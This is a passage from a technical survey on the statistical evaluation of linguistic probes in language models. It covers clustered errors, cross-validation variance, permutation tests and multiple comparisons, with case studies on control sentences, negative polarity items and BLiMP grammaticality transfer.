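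Clustered standard errors avoid having to assume a correlation. For each group $c$, let $D_c$ be the number of correct labels in the group minus the number it would have at the overall accuracy. With $n$ sentences in all, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^{2}}$$

$D_c$ is far from zero when the probe tends to classify the sentences in a group all correctly or all incorrectly. Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test and multiplied it by 1.88 on a maths test that gives each question in several languages. Probing studies that count translations of one sentence as separate items may therefore underestimate their standard errors.

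Minimal pairs can instead make accuracy vary less than the binomial formula implies. A probe that responds mostly to the topic of a pair gives both sentences the same label, so it gets one right and one wrong. Clustering by pair handles this case too, because $D_c$ is then close to zero for most pairs.

### When the claim is about new constructions

Suppose a study holds out seven constructions in turn, with 2,000 test sentences each, and finds an average accuracy of 0.70. Pooling all 14,000 sentences gives a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 0.8 percentage points. This interval applies only to new sentences of the same seven constructions, and it assumes that the sentences are independent.

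A claim about other constructions rests on only seven observations, one accuracy per construction. If these accuracies average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.12, the standard error of the average is $0.12/\sqrt7=0.045$. The standard deviation is itself uncertain with so few observations, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.45, from the $t$ distribution with six degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96. The interval runs from 0.59 to 0.81, a half-width of 11 points. Testing more sentences per construction would barely narrow the interval. Reducing the half-width to 5 points would take about 25 constructions.

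This calculation treats the seven constructions as a random draw from a large population, which they seldom are. Researchers tend to pick well-studied constructions that are easy to turn into templates. Uncertainty is lower when the constructions are drawn at random from a small population. The survey-sampling formula that Qiu uses multiplies the variance between groups by $1-t/T$, where $t$ is the number of groups sampled and $T$ the number that exist. If a family has only nine constructions and the study tested seven at random, the half-width shrinks from 11 points to about 5. If the claim concerns only the seven constructions tested, the variance between them does not contribute to the error bar.

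The seven accuracies are also not independent, because in leave-one-construction-out training any two probes share five of their six training constructions. The cells of a transfer matrix are not independent either. Seven constructions give 42 off-diagonal cells, but a construction that is hard to decode lowers all six cells in its column, and one that makes a poor training set lowers all six in its row.

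A mixed-effects model can represent this pattern. For a probe trained on construction $i$ and tested on sentence $k$ of construction $j$, one version is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_{ij}+u_i+v_j+w_k$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is a property of the pair, such as whether both constructions belong to the same phenomenon, and $\beta_1$ is the effect of interest. The terms $u_i$, $v_j$ and $w_k$ are random adjustments for the training construction, the test construction and the sentence. The model estimates the variance of each kind of adjustment and widens the error bar on $\beta_1$ accordingly. With only four or five constructions, however, the estimated variance between them is very rough, whatever software is used.

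### Why cross-validation folds are dependent

Researchers with few sentences often use k-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into $k$ equal parts, or folds, train a probe on all but one fold, and test it on the remaining one. They repeat this for each fold and average the results, so every sentence is used for testing exactly once. Grouped cross-validation does the same but keeps related sentences in one fold. The groups may be minimal pairs, templates or verbs. When they are constructions, the procedure is leave-one-construction-out training.

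It is tempting to treat the folds as separate experiments and compute a standard error from the spread of their accuracies. But with ten folds, any two training sets have eight of their nine parts in common. Each test sentence also appears in the training sets of all the other folds. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, showed that the true variance has three parts:

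$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2+\frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega+\frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of sentences, $m$ is the number in each fold, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single score. Two scores in the same fold have covariance $\omega$ because the same probe produced both. Two scores in different folds have covariance $\gamma$ because of the shared data.

Tiny covariances matter because increasing $n$ shrinks the first term but does not necessarily shrink them. With 2,000 sentences in five folds and accuracy near 50%, the first term is $0.25/2000=0.000125$. A $\gamma$ of only 0.0001, which is 1/2,500 of the variance of a score, adds 0.00008 and raises the total by 64%. In simulations by Bengio and Grandvalet, the contribution of $\gamma$ was large for small samples. When the data contained outliers, it was comparable to that of $\sigma^2$ even with many examples.

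They also proved that no formula can give an unbiased estimate of the variance from one cross-validation run for every data distribution. An unbiased estimator would have to be a weighted sum of products of pairs of scores. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the total weights on products of a score with itself, with another score in its fold, and with a score in another fold. Matching the variance requires $a=1/n$, $b=(m-1)/n$ and $c=(n-m)/n$, which add up to 1. But the expected value of every product also includes the square of the mean score, and these terms cancel only if $a+b+c=0$, so no such estimator exists. Leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold is a single item, has the same problem. Repeating the procedure with new folds does not solve it either, because it reuses the same data.

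Many studies use repeated random splits instead of folds. Suppose a researcher splits 2,000 sentences at random into 1,600 for training and 400 for testing, does this 100 times, and divides the standard deviation $S$ of the 100 accuracies by $\sqrt{100}$. That amounts to claiming 40,000 independent test sentences when only 2,000 exist. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction for $J$ splits:

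$$\mathrm{SE}=S\sqrt{\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}=S\sqrt{0.01+0.25}=0.51\,S$$

The uncorrected standard error is $0.10\,S$, about five times too small. If the probe is right 80% of the time, $S$ will be around 0.02, so the uncorrected standard error is 0.002 and the corrected one is 0.010. The corrected value is close to the 0.009 that the binomial formula gives for 2,000 sentences. Adding more splits reduces only the first term under the root.

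The correction assumes that the correlation between splits depends only on their sizes. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) object in *Cross-validation* that it therefore does not measure the covariance that causes the problem. Researchers have proposed many methods for constructing confidence intervals, but few have formal guarantees. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) gives this as its reason for comparing them in benchmark experiments.

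Probing researchers can often avoid this problem, unlike most users of cross-validation. If a program generates the sentences, it can generate separate training and test sets for each repetition. Then $\gamma$ is zero, and Bengio and Grandvalet show that an unbiased estimate of the variance exists. But the sets are only as independent as the templates and words used to build them. Twenty training sets built from one template and the same 50 verbs cannot show how a probe would do with other verbs.

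### Two things called nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation chooses a probe's settings without using the test data. An inner loop of cross-validation, run only on the training folds, picks the layer or regularisation strength, and the outer fold then measures the chosen probe's accuracy. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (2016), which gives guidelines for classifiers of brain scans, recommends this for all tuning. It also recommends repeated splits with 20% of the data left out, and advises against leave-one-out testing because its results are more variable.

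When testing on held-out constructions, the inner loop must also hold out constructions. With seven constructions, the researcher sets one aside, runs leave-one-construction-out training on the other six at every layer, picks the layer with the best average accuracy, retrains the probe there on all six, and tests it on the seventh. The chosen layer may differ between rounds, so the final accuracy measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

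Bates and colleagues also use the name "nested cross-validation" for a method of computing error bars. It holds out one fold, runs ordinary cross-validation on the rest, and compares the resulting estimate with the error on the held-out fold. The squared difference reflects both the estimate's error and noise from the fold's finite size. The method estimates that noise separately and subtracts it, then averages over many random splits. The square root of the result serves as the standard error.

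In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, using a form of logistic regression, ordinary cross-validation intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Nested cross-validation intervals were about one and a half times as wide and missed it about 13% of the time. Probe data often have a similar shape, with perhaps a hundred sentences and thousands of numbers in each hidden state. Nested cross-validation is slow because, with ten folds, every repetition takes 100 fits. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) is one attempt to reduce the computing time. Fitting a mass-mean probe only requires averaging vectors, so repeating it takes little time.

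In the same work, Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on many samples of the same size better than it estimates the error of the particular model in hand. Simulations with logistic regression gave a similar but weaker result. This suits studies of language models quite well, since the question is normally what a probe of this kind can find, not how good one probe's weights are.

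### Resampling groups and shuffling labels

The cluster bootstrap gives error bars for grouped sentences without a formula. The researcher draws whole groups at random with replacement until the sample has as many groups as the original, computes the accuracy, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these accuracies. If the researcher resamples existing scores without retraining the probe, the interval accounts for variation between groups of test sentences but not for variation in the training data. Retraining the probe in each repetition accounts for both, but copies of the same sentence must not fall on both sides of a train-test split, or the probe will be trained on some of its test items.

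The cluster bootstrap fails when there are few groups. Qiu checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true score. With ten templates of ten problems each, the cluster bootstrap's intervals contained it 85% of the time, compared with 51% for intervals that treated the problems as independent. With programming tasks from two software projects, the cluster bootstrap's figure was 53%, and with a single project it was zero, because one project contains no information about differences between projects. Intervals widened by a correlation estimated from earlier data contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. A probing study with three or four constructions could similarly use the spread between constructions from an earlier study with more of them, provided that the probes and the constructions are similar.

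A permutation test estimates how often an accuracy as high as the observed one would arise if the labels had no relation to the hidden states. The researcher can shuffle only the test labels and rescore the existing probe, or shuffle the training labels as well and train a new probe for each shuffle. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that the first version tests whether this particular classifier beats chance, while the second tests whether the procedure can learn any classifier that does. The second version is usually the right one for a claim about what a model encodes.

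Retraining the probe for each shuffle also gives the shuffled runs the same procedural biases as the real run, so the two can be compared fairly. For example, in leave-one-out testing with 24 items of each class, removing an item leaves its class in the minority, so a classifier that always guesses the more common training label scores 0%.

The shuffling has to preserve the group structure. For minimal pairs, the natural method is to swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) permutes labels for whole groups of examples and trains a classifier on each permuted dataset. It notes that with $M$ possible relabellings, the p-value cannot fall below $1/M$.

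One way to test whether constructions share a code is to reverse every label in randomly chosen constructions and rerun the leave-one-construction-out test. Each construction stays as decodable as before, but any agreement between their directions disappears. With $k$ constructions there are $2^k$ patterns of reversal, but only $2^{k-1}$ count as different because reversing all the labels at once leaves every accuracy unchanged. With five constructions, the smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/16$, or about 0.06, so a study cannot reach the usual 5% level on this test, however clear its results. With six, the smallest is $1/32$, or about 0.03.

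### Many cells and many layers

Training a probe on each of 40 BLiMP datasets and testing it on the other 39 gives 1,560 off-diagonal accuracies. If none of them reflected real transfer, about 78 would still pass a test at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.00003, and keeps the risk of even one false positive below 5%. To reach that threshold with a permutation test, a researcher would have to retrain each probe more than 31,000 times. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $r$ for which the $r$th p-value is at most $0.05\,r/1560$, and counts every result up to that rank as significant. Under fairly general conditions, this keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results below 5%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for evaluating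 language models, includes such corrections, along with clustered errors, bootstraps and paired tests.

Picking the best layer is also a multiple comparison, but it is easier to overlook because the results show only one number. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the effect of such choices on brain scans. He used recordings of a person looking at faces and places, and reversed the labels in every second session so that no classifier should have beaten 50%. He then ran nearly 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. Some variants reached 57% with six sessions and 71% with four, so a researcher who tried them all and reported only the best would have claimed an effect that did not exist.

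A permutation test can correct for choosing the best layer if the researcher repeats that choice for every shuffle of the labels. For each shuffle, the researcher trains probes at every layer and records only the highest accuracy. The highest accuracy on the real labels must then exceed those from the shuffled labels. The test also accounts for the tendency of similar layers to give similar accuracies, because the shuffled runs use the same hidden states.

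### A worked case: 48 control sentences

Linguists call the pattern in "John promised Mary to leave" subject control, and the one in "John told Mary to leave" object control. Lu and colleagues used 48 such sentences, eight of each type in each of English, Chinese and German. They trained logistic regression probes to predict which noun performs the action of the lower verb ("leave"), using hidden states from five combinations of the two nouns and that verb. For every layer and combination, they trained on 47 sentences and tested on the remaining one. The main accuracy reported for each of the seven models is the best over all layers and combinations.

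Across three training runs with different random seeds, the largest standard deviation in accuracy was 0.064. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters it was zero, because all three runs scored 0.625. This shows only that the starting weights didn't affect the score. Every run used the same sentences, so the standard deviation doesn't include the uncertainty from testing on only 48 of them. A 95% binomial interval for 0.625 on 48 sentences extends about 14 percentage points either way.

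A cluster bootstrap over 16 groups of translations gave a better idea of the uncertainty. The 95% intervals for individual results were 23 to 42 percentage points wide. Differences between models need similar caution. Instruction tuning lowered the best probe accuracy on the smallest Qwen model from 0.938 to 0.833, or from 45 correct sentences to 40. Even if the two probes differed only on those five sentences, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.06.

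Choosing the best cell adds to these problems. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, so five combinations give 80 cells. Suppose none contains any information, so each gets 24 of the 48 sentences right on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. If $F(x)$ is the probability that one cell gets at most $x$ right, the best of 80 independent cells gets at most $x$ right with probability $F(x)^{80}$. The best score then averages 32.3, an accuracy of 0.67, and would have to reach 36, or 0.75, to be significant at the 5% level.

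The two weakest headline results, 0.604 for the base version of Gemma 4 E4B and 0.625 for the instruction-tuned Llama, are no evidence that the probes found anything. Both are below the average best score that 80 independent cells would reach by guessing. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, however, so the 80 cells amount to fewer independent attempts. If they amounted to only ten, the average best score from guessing would be 0.61, and the best score would still be 0.625 or more 44% of the time.

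This objection doesn't undermine the strong results, at least if the sentences are independent. Cells at chance would almost never produce the perfect score on Qwen3-14B. Mid-range scores are weaker evidence. In the extreme case where all three translations of a sentence are always right or wrong together, the 48 sentences count as 16, and the best of 80 independent cells at chance would score 0.79 on average, close to the 0.812 scored by the base version of Llama 3.2 1B.

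Leave-one-out testing also leaves close relatives of the test sentence in the training set. All eight German subject-control sentences use the verb "versprach" ("promised"), so a probe tested on one of them has trained on seven others with the same verb and the same answer. Holding out one main verb at a time, as Lu and colleagues also did, removes these relatives. At layer 17 of Qwen3-14B, the average accuracies over three seeds were:

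| Hidden states used | Subject control, one sentence out | Subject control, verb out | Object control, one sentence out | Object control, verb out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both nouns | 0.819 | 0.681 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Second noun and verb | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.958 | 0.986 |
| First noun and verb | 0.972 | 0.889 | 0.875 | 0.903 |
| Both nouns and verb | 0.903 | 0.889 | 0.847 | 0.861 |
| Verb only | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.972 | 0.903 |

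The perfect score with verb-only features fell to 0.889, so part of it depended on the verb having appeared in the training data. Noun-only features had the largest drop, from 0.819 to 0.681. The researchers chose these as the features least exposed to the verb, but "Mary" comes after "promised", so its hidden state can still carry information about the verb.

Each column covers 24 sentences that all have the same correct answer, so the Wilson interval for an accuracy of 0.681 runs from 0.48 to 0.83. A probe could do well on one type by favouring its label, so it makes sense to average the two types. For noun-only features with the verb held out, the average is 0.74, with an interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.84 on 48 sentences. That is above 0.50, but the interval is probably too narrow because any claim about new verbs depends on only nine different main verbs in the 24 subject-control sentences.

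The other six models did much worse. When the probes used the second noun and the verb, at each model's best layer for subject control, accuracy fell from 0.917 to 0.500 for the base version of the smallest Qwen and from 0.917 to 0.250 for the base version of Llama 3.2 1B. Both had scored almost as well as Qwen3-14B in the leave-one-out test. Accuracy on object control stayed high in every model, so the probes may have tended to predict object control whenever the verb was unfamiliar. Holding out "versprach" encourages this because it leaves 16 subject-control sentences and 24 object-control ones.

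Lu and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best cell makes their headline figures optimistic, and say that the verb-out test bounds the excess. The bound is only partial, because they chose the layers for that test by their accuracy on the same 48 sentences. The neighbouring layers provide better evidence. On Qwen3-14B, with the second noun and the verb as features, both kinds of accuracy stayed above 0.9 for subject control at every layer from 12 to 25, which a lucky choice of layer cannot explain.

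### Choosing the layer on the source data

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, chose which layer to probe without using the test data, so trying many layers could not inflate the test results. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained grammaticality probes on 80% of this data and used the other 20% to choose the layer and the strength of regularisation. They then tested the chosen probes on BLiMP and other collections of sentences.

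This protection has a drawback, since the best layer for the source data may not be the best for transfer. In the earlier model, a hidden state contains a shared code $a$ and a code $c_k$ specific to its construction. Suppose that $a$ has length 1 and $c_k$ length 2 at one layer, while at another they have lengths 1.5 and 1. A mass-mean probe trained on a single construction scores 0.99 on new sentences of that construction at the first layer and 0.96 at the second. On a different construction, it scores 0.67 and 0.89 respectively. A researcher who chooses the layer by source accuracy picks the first and reports 0.67. This is a valid estimate of how well that procedure transfers, but it understates how much of the code the two constructions share. Choosing the layer by leave-one-construction-out accuracy within the training set would favour the second layer, still without using the test construction.

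## Grammaticality probes moved between constructions in controlled sentence sets

Researchers have tested the transfer of grammaticality classifiers by moving a classifier between the environments of a single rule, by computing a transfer matrix for 40 datasets, and by training on randomly damaged text and testing on benchmarks that linguists designed.

### Nine environments for "any" and "ever"

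English allows negative polarity items such as "any" and "ever" only in certain environments. Warstadt and colleagues generated 136,000 sentences covering nine of them:

| Environment | Example |
|---|---|
| Adverbs | The guests rarely love any actors. |
| Conditionals | If he passes any schools, he will stop. |
| Determiner negation | No customers met any dancers. |
| Sentential negation | The drivers have not met any customers. |
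| "Only" | Only the children know any dancers. |
| Quantifiers | Every actress who knows any students sings. |
| Embedded questions | The boys wonder whether she met any doctors. |
| Simple questions | Has the guy met any teenagers? |
| Superlatives | She is the nicest actress that any customers met. |

According to a popular theory, these environments allow inferences from a set to its subsets. "I haven't been to France" implies "I haven't been to Paris", but "I have been to France" does not imply "I have been to Paris". The theory does not cover questions or "only", and linguists have not agreed on any property that unites all nine environments, so a model could have learned each one separately.

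The researchers trained classifiers to judge whether a sentence is acceptable, using BERT and five choices of training data:

| Training data | Type of test |
|---|---|
| The test environment | Within-distribution |
| Each other environment separately, with the results averaged | Single-source transfer |
| All the other environments together | Leave-one-construction-out |
| All nine environments | No construction held out |
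| CoLA, over 10,000 examples from the linguistics literature | New dataset |

They scored the classifiers by the Matthews correlation between predicted and true labels:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count the acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the classifier labels correctly. $FP$ counts the unacceptable sentences it accepts, and $FN$ counts the acceptable ones it rejects. The correlation is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the truth, even if one label is more common, as it is here. Only three of the eight sentences in a typical set are unacceptable, and for simple questions only one in four is.

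When the training and test sentences came from the same environment, the correlation was 1.0 in all nine environments. Holding out the test environment from training lowered it in every one. It stayed above 0.9 for some, including conditionals and sentential negation, but fell to 0.58 for simple questions. For example, if 250 of 1,000 simple-question sentences were unacceptable, a classifier that accepted all 750 acceptable sentences and rejected only 100 of the unacceptable ones would have a correlation of 0.58. Its accuracy would be 85%, compared with 75% for accepting every sentence.

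A shortage of data probably didn't cause the drop, since the leave-one-out classifiers had about eight times as many training sentences as the perfect ones. The form of simple questions is a more likely cause. In the other eight environments, a recognisable word such as "not", "only" or "whether" licenses "any". In "Has the guy met any teenagers?", the position of "has" licenses it, and the unacceptable version, "The guy has met any teenagers", contains the same words. A classifier that had learned which words tend to license "any" would have little basis for telling the two apart.

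Training these classifiers also changed BERT's weights, so they are not probes in the strict sense. Their success shows that BERT can learn a rule from eight environments and apply it to a ninth, but not that its original hidden states already encoded the rule. Warstadt and colleagues trained separate probes, with BERT's weights frozen, to detect licensors, polarity items and scope. Before BERT had any acceptability training, the probes detected licensors almost perfectly from its hidden states but detected scope inconsistently. Training BERT on the polarity sentences improved scope detection, so the training changed the information a probe could find. Even then, the results were poor when superlatives, quantifiers or adverbs were the held-out environment.

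Jumelet and colleagues later ran the leave-one-out test on frozen models. They trained linear probes to detect whether an environment allows inferences from sets to subsets, the property in the popular theory. A probe trained on all the environments was 97% accurate. Holding out any one of nine classes of environment lowered accuracy, but it remained high. They concluded that the encoding of this property overlaps substantially between environments, and that the 97% accuracy depended partly on information specific to some environments.

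### How the scoring changes the result

Warstadt and colleagues scored minimal pairs in two ways. Absolute scoring counts a pair as correct only if the classifier accepts the good sentence and rejects the bad one. Gradient scoring counts a pair as correct if the good sentence gets the higher score, even if the classifier accepts both or rejects both.

A simple model shows how far apart these measures can be. Suppose a probe gives each sentence the score $u+s+\varepsilon$. The term $u$ reflects the topic and words that the two members of a pair share, and has a standard deviation of 2. The label $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at zero, the same probe earns these scores:

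| Measure | Correct when | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute pairs | Both labels are right | 0.35 |
| Single sentences | The label is right | 0.67 |
| AUC | A good sentence outscores a random bad one | 0.74 |
| Gradient pairs | A good sentence outscores its own partner | 0.92 |

Gradient scoring removes $u$, because both members of the pair have it. The other measures keep $u$, so a sentence's topic can push its score to the wrong side of the threshold. Consistent with this, BERT's gradient scores were almost perfect in nearly all environments, including for pairs that differed in the licensor or in scope, while its absolute scores on those pairs were lower and varied between environments. Reporting only gradient scores would have hidden most of this variation.

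The true labels also don't always match human judgements. The researchers asked 20 English speakers to rate each of 500 sentences, and the ratings agreed with the labels 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 87.3% for "ever" but only 78.3% for "any", perhaps because "any" has another reading, as in "any child can do it". For simple questions, most raters accepted a third of the sentences labelled unacceptable. The classifiers' correlation of 1.0 therefore measures agreement with the rules that generated the sentences, which people follow less consistently.

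### A transfer matrix for 40 datasets

Li and Kim's study covers many more grammatical rules and leaves the models' weights unchanged. They first trained mass-mean probes on a mixed set of example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested them on all 67 BLiMP datasets. The probes succeeded on 9 datasets for Pythia-14m, the smallest of the 25 models, and on at least 27 for every other model, including 63 for Qwen3-14B.

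For 40 of these datasets, they also tested every pairing of training and test dataset, 1,600 per model, using hidden states from either the final token or the critical word, where the ungrammatical sentence first goes wrong. At the final token, the share of successful pairings ranged from 7.81% for Pythia-14m to 94.38% for Llama 3.1 8B, and model size accounted for 59% of the variation between models. Probes succeeded on more pairings at the final token, but successful probes were more accurate at the critical word. The average success rate across models was 55.9%, so the broad transfer in the largest models is not typical.

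Two comparisons in this study seem to conflict. Probes were more accurate within a phenomenon than across phenomena, by 6.6 points at the final token and 14.0 at the critical word. Yet excluding the cells where the training and test datasets belong to the same phenomenon lowered the average success rate by only 2.2 points at the final token and 4.1 at the critical word.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. The 40 datasets fall into 11 phenomena, and only 212 of the 1,600 cells pair two datasets from the same one, counting the 40 cells on the diagonal. Removing 13% of the cells cannot change an average much. If $W$ is the success rate within phenomena and $C$ the rate across them, then

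$$\text{overall rate}-C=\frac{212}{1600}\,(W-C)$$

A fall of 2.2 points therefore means that $W$ is about 17 points higher than $C$, and a fall of 4.1 points means it is about 31 points higher. Success is considerably more likely within a phenomenon, even though most successes occur between different phenomena.

The accuracy advantage may partly reflect which datasets are in each group. The eight datasets on agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "these dogs", supply the test sentences for 30% of the within-phenomenon cells but only 18% of the others. If these agreement errors are easy to detect, this imbalance raises the within-phenomenon average for reasons unrelated to transfer. Comparing cells within each column would remove the problem, because the test sentences would stay the same.

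BLiMP also treats some closely related errors as separate phenomena. It counts number errors between determiner and noun, between subject and verb, and between a noun and a pronoun such as "themselves" as three phenomena. A probe that detected only number mismatches could transfer between them. But only 152 of the 1,388 cross-phenomenon cells connect these three phenomena, too few to account for a success rate above 90%.

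### What counts as a success

Li and Kim count a probe as successful if it has a significant advantage of at least five points over shuffled labels, so a successful probe can still label 45% of the sentences wrongly. Even in the five models with the strongest results, successful English probes averaged only 66.6% accuracy, or about one error in every three sentences.

Such a probe may still have detected a real property of the hidden states. A mass-mean probe cannot down-weight noisy dimensions, and Li and Kim did not search for the best layer, so their accuracies probably understate what a more flexible probe could achieve. They also scored single sentences against a fixed threshold, which is harder than comparing two paired sentences. When they compared pairs, the probes did up to 13.4 points worse than the model's own sentence probabilities in small models and up to 6.9 points better in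 large ones.

The five-point requirement matters because Li and Kim refitted each probe 100 times. If the accuracy of a single fit has a standard deviation of five points, the average of 100 fits has a standard error of only half a point. An advantage of one point over a known baseline would then be statistically significant but of little interest.

The spread over refits measures only the variation from drawing different training sentences from one dataset, so it can't be used to estimate how the probe would do on a 41st dataset or on a phenomenon that BLiMP omits. For that estimate, the effective sample size is closer to the 11 phenomena than to the 1,600 cells. Four of the phenomena (determiner-noun agreement, polarity items, subject-verb agreement and pronoun binding) supply 185 of the 212 within-phenomenon cells.

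After Li and Kim used a regression to remove the effects of sentence length, shared words and similar hidden states, accuracy was still well above the shuffled-label level and still higher within phenomena than across them. But the regression has no term for the kind of grammatical error, so it would not correct for transfer that occurs because both datasets contain number mismatches.

### Training on damaged text

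Wang and colleagues damaged each training sentence instead of choosing particular constructions to train on. They inserted one to five random words, deleted one to five words, or shuffled five consecutive words. For example, deletion turned "They allowed this country to be credible" into "They allowed to be credible". A language model classified 6.28% of 5,000 damaged sentences as acceptable, so some of the training labels are wrong.

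The researchers trained logistic regression probes on the last token's hidden state in six models with one to nine billion parameters. They tested the probes on the English benchmarks BLiMP, CoLA and SyntaxGym, the last of which is a smaller collection of test sentences for syntax. On BLiMP, the probes' AUC was between 0.71 and 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for sentence probability. On CoLA, it was about 0.75 to 0.82, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for probability. Both did worse on SyntaxGym, where the probes' AUC was about 0.58 to 0.69 and probability was close to chance.

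The BLiMP results varied a good deal between phenomena. These are averages over the six models:

| Phenomenon | Probe AUC | Probability AUC | Probe, pairs | Probability, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Irregular forms | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Pronoun agreement | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
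| Argument structure | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Polarity items | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Control and raising | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Binding | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Island effects | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Ellipsis | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Quantifiers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The probe had a higher AUC than probability in 71 of the 72 combinations of model and phenomenon, and tied in the other. Its advantage was smaller when sentences were compared in pairs, where probability did better on pronoun agreement and ellipsis. Pairing helps probability more because the two sentences in a pair have similar meanings, so much of the variation in probability unrelated to grammar cancels out.

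The ranking may reflect the training data, in which random insertions and deletions tend to produce clashes between neighbouring words, as in "these dog". In a binding error such as "The girl who knows the boys admires themselves", every pair of neighbouring words is normal and the error lies in the relation between "girl" and "themselves". This explanation doesn't fully fit the results, since polarity items also depend on distant words and the probe handled them fairly well.

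On BLiMP, the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B ranges from 0.64 for quantifiers to 0.94 for determiner-noun agreement. Both ends of the 95% confidence interval for its overall AUC round to 0.76. The researchers' intervals do not reflect the variation between constructions because they cover only new sentences from the same datasets.

Moving from damaged text to BLiMP changes the dataset, the vocabulary and the type of error at once, which makes this a demanding test. The constructions are not strictly held out, though, because the training set may contain a few examples of the errors in BLiMP. For example, deleting "not" from a sentence with "any" creates a polarity error. Wang and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, and probes trained on BLiMP detected the damaged sentences with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. A sentence with several words missing is probably easy to detect after almost any training, so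 the contrast between the two directions does not show that BLiMP is a much better training set.

### Sentence probability as a rival explanation

A grammaticality probe might simply have found the model's estimate of how likely a sentence is. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain when grammaticality and probability should coincide. They treat a sentence as the result of choosing a message $m$ and then expressing it, either correctly or with an error:

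$$P(\text{sentence})=\sum_{m,\,g}P(\text{sentence}\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar and 0 otherwise. Suppose an error occurs with a small probability $\epsilon$, and $K$ different errors are possible at each step. Under their assumptions, a grammatical sentence has probability about $P(m)(1-\epsilon)$. A version with one error has probability about $P(m)\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)/K$, if other messages contribute little. The grammatical sentence is therefore about $K/\epsilon$ times as probable, whatever the message. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $K=100$, this ratio is 10,000.

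When two sentences express different messages, the probabilities of those messages don't cancel out. If an ungrammatical sentence expresses a message 100,000 times as common as that of a grammatical one, the ungrammatical sentence will be more probable. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As the theory predicts, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and probability separated unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly.

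Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, are more sceptical. In eight models, they compared the effect of grammatical errors on probability with the effects of rarer wording, odd meanings and inappropriate contexts. They conclude that probability differences cannot show that a model represents syntax, and that claims that it does must be tested another way. Hu and colleagues would reply that a well-controlled pair is informative and that poor separation outside such pairs is to be expected. This disagreement is about what probabilities reveal, so it doesn't settle whether the hidden states encode grammaticality separately.

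Li and Kim tested whether probes rely on probability by training them on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which reverses the usual link between grammaticality and probability. This produced gains of up to 6.12 points as well as the small losses already mentioned. They also trained probes on the opposite selection, which strengthens the usual link. If the probes relied on probability, this should have affected the results, but accuracy changed by only $-2.61$ to $+1.53$ points. Except in the smallest models, nearly every probe that succeeded with ordinary training data also succeeded with the reversed data.

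Wang and colleagues reached a similar result by comparing scores. The rank correlation between probe score and sentence probability was 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP and no higher than 0.47 on any English benchmark. Adding sentence probability as an input did not consistently improve the probe. A separate regression on the last token's hidden state explained 51% to 68% of the variance in sentence probability, so this information was available to the grammaticality probe, but the probe ranked sentences substantially differently.

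Both studies measured the probability of whole sentences, but an error often makes one word very surprising even in a sentence that is probable overall. Selecting sentences by their total probability does not remove this local surprise, so a probe could learn to detect it instead of grammaticality. The best evidence against that explanation comes from sentences that are surprising for reasons other than grammar.

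### Plausibility as a rival explanation

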